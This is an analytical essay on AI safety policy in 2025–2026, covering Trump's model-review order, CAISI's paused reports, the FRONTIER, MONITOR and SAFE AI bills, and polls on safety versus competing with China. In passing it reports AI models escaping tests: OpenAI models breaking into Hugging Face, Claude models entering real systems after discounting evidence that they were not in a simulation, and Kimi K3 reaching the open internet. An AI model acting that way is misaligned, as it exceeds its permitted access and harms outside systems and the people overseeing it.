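Trump's criterion tracks the danger more closely than a computing threshold does, because a model trained with less computing power can still be good at hacking. The government also learns more from direct access to a model than from a company's account of its own tests. But Biden's reporting duty began when a company planned a training run, while a review shortly before release may come too late to catch a model that misbehaves inside the laboratory. The 2026 order also doesn't cover biological weapons, although CAISI could still test for them under its separate agreements.

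### From voluntary review to control over access

Officials soon asked for more than a 30-day look. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). Export controls had already led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from foreign markets. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) described swift opposition to what looked like an abrupt change of policy.

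In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies and other organizations could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided this themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not provide approvals for AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

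Both accounts could be accurate, because a government that buys a company's products and controls its exports can obtain a delay without issuing a formal approval. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that technology companies were proposing safety measures to the White House partly to keep their federal contracts, while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

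An official said the framework for the voluntary reviews was ready in early August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the White House had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In late August, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

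By mid-October the framework was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system and asked which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question mattered to the UK, whose AISI had gone without access to Anthropic's newest model in September.

The criticism is sound, though "licensing" may be too strong a word for a system with no published legal requirement. Under Biden's order, a company knew the threshold and could release its model after reporting. Under Trump's, a company with a covered model might have to wait on officials for reasons that no regulation stated and that it could not easily challenge in court. Such a wait is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's warning that same June that America could not spare a month. If staggering the release of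 GPT-5.6 did not endanger the American lead, a published 30-day test would be unlikely to do so.

### The pause in CAISI's reports

The government told the public less about AI models as it gained access to more of them. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the June order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much of that work to make public.

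Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on 30 June and asked the national cyber director and the president's science adviser to let CAISI resume publishing. In the headline of his statement, Budd gave America's "competitive edge" as the reason (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July, three months after taking the job, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting head. In a letter of 13 August, Khanna cited press reports that the White House had pushed out both Burns and Fall, and that CAISI had removed documents about its agreements with companies.

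Despite the pause, CAISI and its British counterpart published their joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. But Khanna complained that CAISI's recent evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the 2025 AI Action Plan had directed it to study. He asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September.

Officials have a reasonable case for keeping some test results secret, because a detailed report on how a model broke into a system could help someone repeat the attack. That risk does not apply to findings on whether a Chinese chatbot repeats party slogans, and it is a poor reason to withhold overall scores, which customers and state regulators could use to judge developers' safety claims.

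### Break-ins, resignations and the September accord

The June order was a response to people using AI to hack. In the summer, models began breaking into computers without anyone asking them to. The first case was OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cyber security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

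A review before release would not have prevented these incidents, because they happened while the models were still in testing. They therefore supported calls for outside oversight of work within the laboratories, which the order had not provided.

Resignations added to the alarm. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with his warning about extinction, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, said he personally put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Hubinger thought current models posed little risk. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

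Members of Congress pushed for AI legislation in September, but Congress did not vote on it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published on 13 September, Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, called for a law that would put independent monitors inside every leading AI company. He said the past decade had shown what happens when Congress lets technology companies regulate themselves. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that on 15 September Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had fought the 2025 moratorium, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

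On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called the accord "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

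The call for self-regulation came at an awkward time, because the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force started work with a 120-day deadline and told laboratories to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

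On 3 December, the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, according to a Semafor report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). The six companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

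If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have auditors a year before the Illinois audit requirement begins. But the accord is non-binding, so a company could miss a deadline or choose a lenient auditor without breaking the law.

### Three years of preemption and the FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress began as a proposal that developers accept some federal duties in exchange for a ban on states imposing their own. On 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft became known as the Great American AI Act.

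The draft would have written CAISI into law for the first time. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that CAISI would license "independent verification organisations" to audit frontier developers, with a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. Safety groups liked the audits, but NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that they could expose trade secrets.

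Some of the draft's definitions were wider than those in state law and others were narrower. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that companies would have to report safety incidents even if they caused no actual harm, but that the draft left out models deceiving their developers. The draft also exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, while the state laws apply some duties to small frontier developers.

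Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its "sweeping" preemption would make it do more harm than good. The June draft included real federal duties, so the dispute was over how much state law to give up in exchange for them. The objection that defeated the 2025 moratorium was different, because the moratorium offered the states nothing in return.

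#### The July bill

Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Representative Obernolte, includes a statement from one of the Democrats, Scott Peters of California, who preferred uniform national standards to differing rules in fifty states.

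The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts their developers into three tiers, as the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and have a yearly audit.
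- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also retain a licensed verification organisation that can examine its records at any time.

The verification organisation would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a sensible question but very hard to audit, since there is no agreed way to weigh benefits such as future medical discoveries against a small chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack.

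The bill would close the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed in California's law. It would make loss of control of a model a reportable incident, and its summary does not mention any requirement of death or injury.

The penalties are also much heavier. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, while the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that failed to publish a required report for 30 days could owe

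30 × $1 million = $30 million.

If a verification organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new written finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

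The two orders could together stop a model for

45 + 90 = 135 days,

or about four and a half months. For the company with the best American model, that is close to the whole of the shorter estimates of China's lag. Here the competition argument has more force than it does against a disclosure rule. But the order would stop one company's model, on evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and leave its American rivals free to continue.

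The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It would give developers a deadline, written reasons and judicial review, none of which came with the request to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

In return, states could not impose new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still enforce general laws, rules on how businesses use AI, and laws protecting children. The preemption covered far fewer subjects than the 2025 moratorium, but it included exactly the state laws on frontier safety.

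### Anthropic's proposal and the midterms

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a government licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an order first and defend it afterwards.

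Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Critics had reason to be surprised, because Anthropic had supported SB 53 and opposed the 2025 moratorium.

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, wrote that AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It found that the industry's campaign groups had done badly and groups favouring safety rules had done well, and it judged strong AI legislation much more likely. The law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

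Democrats do not take control of the House until January 2027, and Trump can veto what they pass, but the election result changed the bargaining over preemption. In June, Trahan had needed Republicans, who ran the House, and many of them wanted preemption. After the election, she could expect a Democratic House within weeks.

In November Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act so that stronger state laws would survive, which amounts to floor preemption. She lost a sponsor over the change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Obernolte was not formally on the new version, though Trahan said the two were still talking. The revised bill would set no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three serious frontier bills in Congress at the start of December.

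### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

The other two bills appeared in the week before 4 December. Like Trahan's, they would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in force.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations to do the testing. Trump had ruled out such licensing in his June order, although Hashim and colleagues thought the bill would in effect formalise what his administration was already doing. With a published procedure, companies would at least know what they had to show.

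The SAFE AI Act goes further. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released it as a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally, so the law would cover the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed other people.

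The draft would also let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The draft is the only bill in the group that tries to control the speed of development, so it conflicts most directly with the competition argument. A cap on capability growth would slow American laboratories by design, while Chinese laboratories would face no such cap unless Beijing agreed to one.

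Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, apart from the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model. If it became law on January 1, 2027, companies would not have to meet most of its requirements until July 2028.

| Proposal | Main duties | Enforcement | State law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Audits by licensed organisations | $1 million per violation | Preempted for three years | Draft, replaced in July |
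| FRONTIER Act, July | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | $1 million per violation per day, emergency orders | Preempted on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Introduced 23 July, not law |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluation without licensed evaluators | Government must go to court to block a model | Some laws overridden | Wording under revision |
| FRONTIER Act, revised November | Independent verification, no binding federal standards | Government can block dangerous models | Stronger laws survive | Proposed, Obernolte not a sponsor |
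| MONITOR Act | Approval before release, independent verification | Government can refuse approval | Stronger laws survive | Introduced by Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, limits on pace | Government can block or halt models, liability to third parties | Stronger laws survive | Discussion draft, one Republican backer |

In 18 months the federal debate had moved from a ten-year ban on state AI laws to three bills that would leave the stronger state laws in force. This was partly because Democrats had drafted or co-written all three bills and were about to control Congress. None of the bills had passed either chamber, and most legislation would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

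### China as a reason to test

Supporters of testing also began to cite the race with China. Budd wanted CAISI to publish its reviews so that America would stay ahead. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that the United States should lead in identifying new security threats and safety risks. Nguyen wrote that the task force's purpose was to ensure American leadership in the AI race and protect the public's interests.

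Both sides of the debate over regulation used Kimi K3 as evidence. Sacks had cited it to argue against regulation. Khanna said Chinese models were three to six months behind and concluded that CAISI needed a permanent director and the freedom to publish. His letter added that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment in August and reached the open internet. A researcher quoted in the letter blamed a lack of guardrails in a model that pursues its goal "by any means necessary".

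Khanna's argument is sound, but it is easier to make than the case for regulating American companies, because testing a Chinese model places no burden on OpenAI or Anthropic. It is harder to say whether a small American lead justifies holding back an American model.

Leading models' advantage in hacking over models anyone can download probably gives defenders a short time to prepare. AISI's estimate suggests they have roughly four to seven months after a model like Mythos appears to repair their software before anyone can download a similar model. A 30-day review uses between a seventh and a quarter of that time. Officials and their partners can put the review to use by finding and patching flaws, but if they only hold the model, defenders lose a month. Outsiders cannot tell which has happened because the framework is secret and CAISI's reports are on hold.

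After a summit in September, the United States also announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke.

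Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

The incident channel is the most concrete result. It would be useful if an escaped model from one country attacked computers in the other, but it places no duty on developers in either country.

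## How fast each rule fell, and what explains the ones that lasted

Between January 2025 and December 2026, some safety rules were removed in a day, while others survived repeated attempts to remove them. Comparing them helps explain the difference, though there are too few rules to draw firm conclusions.

### Thirteen rules compared

The table measures the time from a government's first formal step against a rule, such as ordering a review or proposing an amendment, until the change took effect or the attempt failed. Open cases are counted up to 1 December 2026. A rule counts as in force if people were already following it. "Ended" means that nothing replaced the rule, "weakened" means that a lighter version replaced it, and "delayed" means that its duties got a later start date.

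| Safety constraint | Legal form | In force when attacked | Attack | Outcome date | Days | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US developer reporting | Executive order | Yes | 20 Jan 2025 | 20 Jan 2025 | 0 | Ended |
| US rules for federal AI use | OMB memos | Yes | 23 Jan 2025 | 3 Apr 2025 | 70 | Weakened |
| US model-testing agreements | Voluntary agreements | Yes | 23 Jan 2025 | 3 June 2025 | 131 | Kept, strengthened in 2026 |
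| FTC ban on Rytr's review tool | Settlement | Yes | 23 July 2025 | 22 Dec 2025 | 152 | Ended |
| State AI laws, under the proposed moratorium | State statutes | Some | 11 May 2025 | 1 July 2025 | 51 | Kept |
| Colorado's SB 205 | State statute | No | 11 Dec 2025 | 14 May 2026 | 154 | Weakened |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | No | 11 Dec 2025 | Open | 355 | Kept |
| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | No | 19 Dec 2025 | 27 Mar 2026 | 98 | Weakened |
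| EU AI Liability Directive | Proposal | No | 11 Feb 2025 | 11 Feb 2025 | 0 | Ended |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | EU statute | No | July 2025 | 2 Aug 2025 | 32 at most | Kept |
| EU high-risk duties | EU statute | No | 19 Nov 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 250 | Delayed |
| EU AI literacy duty | EU statute | Yes | 19 Nov 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 250 | Weakened |
| UK frontier AI law | Government promise | No | Feb 2025 | Open | More than 640 | Delayed |

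Several entries are debatable. Republicans promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order, and counting from that promise gives about six months instead of zero days. Colorado's governor had wanted to change SB 205 since he signed it in May 2024, and counting from then gives two years instead of 154 days. Trump's December 2025 order did not name SB 53, although an earlier draft did. Hochul and New York's legislators agreed to cut back the RAISE Act before she signed it.

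No EU institution proposed pausing the general-purpose rules in July 2025, so the count for those rules starts when companies requested a pause. British ministers never formally withdrew their promise of a law, but "ended" may describe it better than "delayed". The American testing agreements were voluntary, so strictly speaking they were not duties.

The rows also overlap. Both 250-day entries come from one EU regulation, and the day counts for Colorado and California start from the same order. The table leaves out new rules that nobody had yet tried to remove, such as the Illinois audits and the EU's ban on nudification tools.

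### Four intervals

Four of the periods are worth working out in full:

- Biden's order lasted 366 days to its first anniversary, because 2024 was a leap year, and then 82 more: 366 + 82 = 448 days.
- From its revocation to Trump's order on model testing of 2 June 2026 took a year and 133 days: 365 + 133 = 498 days.
- The moratorium survived from the House vote on 22 May 2025 to the Senate vote on 1 July: 9 + 30 + 1 = 40 days.
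- The EU's delay went from proposal on 19 November 2025 to law in force on 27 July 2026: 11 + 212 + 27 = 250 days.

The gap between the two American orders was 50 days longer than the time the first was in force. The second order was legally weaker because developers can decline the review it offers.

The EU needed 250 days even though its institutions broadly agreed on a delay and had a deadline to meet, whereas Trump could act with one signature. The moratorium's 40 days are not comparable, because that is how long an attempt to suspend rules lasted.

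### What the surviving rules had in common

One body acting alone could undo six of the thirteen entries: Biden's order, the OMB memos, the testing agreements, the Rytr settlement, the EU liability proposal and the British promise. Three of the six ended outright. The other seven are statutes, and removing one takes the agreement of several bodies or a court ruling. None of the seven ended, though legislators weakened or delayed four of them.

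If three endings fell at random among thirteen rules, the chance that all three would land in that group of six is

6/13 × 5/12 × 4/11 ≈ 0.07,

or about one in 14. Counting the British promise as ended would lower the figure to about 0.02. One coding decision can therefore change how strong the pattern looks, and the calculation wrongly assumes that the cases are independent.

The table also cannot separate the effect of legal form from the effect of the number of bodies able to block a change, because the same seven rules have both advantages. Neither factor explains why some statutes did better than others. Colorado, New York and California all require two legislative chambers and a governor to change a law, yet Colorado replaced its act, New York softened its own, and California left SB 53 alone.

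The table doesn't show that duties were harder to remove once they were in force. One of the five rules clearly in force survived intact, compared with two of the seven that were not. But four of the five in force were executive measures or agreements that one body could undo on its own. The fifth, the EU's AI literacy duty, was in a statute, and legislators weakened it.

The number of businesses a statute affects is a better guide to what happened to it. SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to a few large developers, and both survived. Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk and literacy duties covered employers, banks and other businesses across the economy, and legislators weakened or delayed all three. New York fits the pattern, because the legislature cut the RAISE Act until it resembled California's SB 53. Fewer businesses have a reason to oppose a narrow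 rule, and the largest developers already did much of what the frontier laws require.

Biden's reporting requirement was also narrow and cheap to comply with, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Low compliance costs seem to protect a rule only when no single official can remove it.

Incidents explain new rules better than they explain why old ones survived. By August 2025 the Senate had rejected the moratorium, Lutnick had kept the testing institute and the EU's duties for general-purpose AI had started. Anthropic did not announce Mythos until April 2026. Trump's testing order, OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 and Britain's AI clause all came after that. The EU's delay to its high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring software, took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that same month, but a model escaping a test gives legislators little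 reason to hurry rules of that kind.

### Whether the competition argument caused the cuts

If officials cut a rule because of competition with China, they should have been making that argument before they decided, and the rule should have had some connection to the race. Few of the American cases meet both conditions. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order long before DeepSeek released R1. The cuts to the OMB memos fitted his complaints about ideology, and the Rytr case concerned fake reviews.

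A change of party explains these decisions better, but it doesn't explain what happened in Colorado or New York, where Democratic governors pressed for weaker laws, or in Britain, where the party that promised a law failed to introduce one. Defects in the rules also mattered, especially Colorado's heavy documentation requirements and the EU's missing standards.

The argument more plausibly caused the EU's delay. Draghi published his report on competitiveness 14 months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and European leaders cited competitiveness throughout. The clearest case in Washington is the model-testing order, which Trump postponed and then shortened in 2026 to protect America's lead, but the measure he cut was voluntary and had not yet begun.

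#### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in Washington in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. A record $37.2 million of that came in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that 11 large technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying on all issues, including AI, in the first quarter of 2026.

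Anthropic and OpenAI increased their lobbying spending after the early cuts, so the timing does not suggest that this money bought them. In the first quarter of 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order and told OMB to rewrite its memos, Anthropic spent $360,000 and OpenAI $560,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). A year later they spent $1.6 million and $1 million. Spending rose again in the second quarter of 2026, to $1.97 million and $1.2 million, according to Issue One, a political reform group, just as the administration was returning to model testing. Companies lobby more when they expect regulation, so high spending can result from proposed rules as well as cause their removal.

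The companies also wanted different things. Anthropic's lobbying that quarter included export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic had supported SB 53, so its spending cannot simply be counted as pressure for deregulation.

Most of the campaign money arrived too late to explain the first cuts. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025, after the moratorium had failed. NOTUS (2026) reported that the group and its affiliates had raised $125 million by the end of that year, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) put the total at more than $140 million by April 2026. Citation Needed, which tracks the network's filings, shows only $80.8 million raised and $37.3 million spent, probably in part because the network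 includes a non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors. Meta's own groups planned to spend $65 million, according to Sludge (2026).

The group's first target, Alex Bores, lost his race for Congress. But Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. A legislator might still avoid sponsoring a safety bill for fear of becoming the next target, an effect that spending totals would not measure.

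Appointments are a more plausible route for industry influence in early 2025, because officials who already share an industry's views need little lobbying. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that Krishnan had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz and Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

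#### Research on the race story

Transformer traces American talk of an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people at most tasks, and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese companies. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

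OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 submission to the White House and used it to support every proposal, including weaker copyright limits on training data. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer. Supporters of the moratorium also invoked China, but it failed.

This history is good evidence that companies used the argument about the race with China when it suited them. It is weaker evidence that the argument decided policy, because officials drew opposite conclusions from the race. Biden's officials restricted chip sales to China, while Trump's defended them. Transformer is also not neutral in the dispute over chips, because its main funder, by its own disclosure, supported two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's approach.

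In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the policy of cutting oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, removing rules speeds up innovation, and faster innovation makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions and concludes that the idea persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories. Abiri is persuasive that a lead doesn't last long, but he overstates the idea's influence on policy, since Congress did not enact his main example, the moratorium.

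Other critics doubt that the two countries are in a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this race largely a fiction and says the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States. Transformer cites AI+, China's main AI plan, as evidence, since it focuses on using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI.

But that evidence concerns Beijing's aims, and Chinese laboratories can still catch up whatever those aims are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold. American officials who cite the race to justify cutting rules could then help to create it.

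### What voters chose when asked

Polls that asked Americans to choose between AI safety and beating China suggest that voters' desire to beat China does not explain why officials cut safety rules. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported two surveys by the polling company Change Research. Balara (2025) reported one for Fox News, and Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported one by Gallup. The most recent is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

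| Poll | Respondents and date | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | 2,299 registered voters, 23–28 March 2025 | Stricter rules, even if American companies become less competitive globally | Majority for stricter rules |
| Gallup | US adults, 2025 | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
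| Fox News | Registered voters, published 18 December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% for care, 20% for speed |
| Change Research | 2,702 registered voters, 3–7 April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if that might give China the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Quinnipiac | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Require developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

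The April 2026 poll is the best test of the competition argument because it mentioned China and the possible loss of the lead. Swartz found that even in this poll, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. The Fox News question also mentioned China, but it offered a "careful" approach, which few people would reject. None of the questions specified a particular rule or how many months of delay it would cause. A voter who supports "independent safety standards" might still oppose a law that kept a popular product off the market.

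Hearing the argument against regulation does not seem to change support for it much. University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found majorities in both parties receptive to the claim that rules could harm innovation, but they still favoured all five of the survey's proposals for domestic AI rules. An earlier poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, found that the prospect of China leading in AI could soften support for limits. But 66% preferred policies that limit rapid development, against 19% for policies that allow it. In a 2019 experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* tested several messages about an arms race with China, and most barely changed people's views. The exception reduced support for investing more in military AI.

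In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public and the White House agreed on this, at least for the time being.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, found that only 43% thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. While 36% thought China was ahead, only 12% thought the United States was. Many Americans therefore see China as a stronger competitor than test results suggest, yet most still choose safety rules when asked to weigh them against competing with China.

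British opinion appears similar, though the evidence is more limited. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", without mentioning any downside of regulation. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and political ideology made no clear difference to the answers.

Public opinion had limited influence partly because few people vote on AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last on a list of 13 issues in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a new organisation founded by Bores. The result is telling because the sponsor had good reason to want AI ranked higher.

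Later that month, the AP-NORC research centre polled 2,140 adults and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so voters who disliked the cuts had little reason to switch parties over them.
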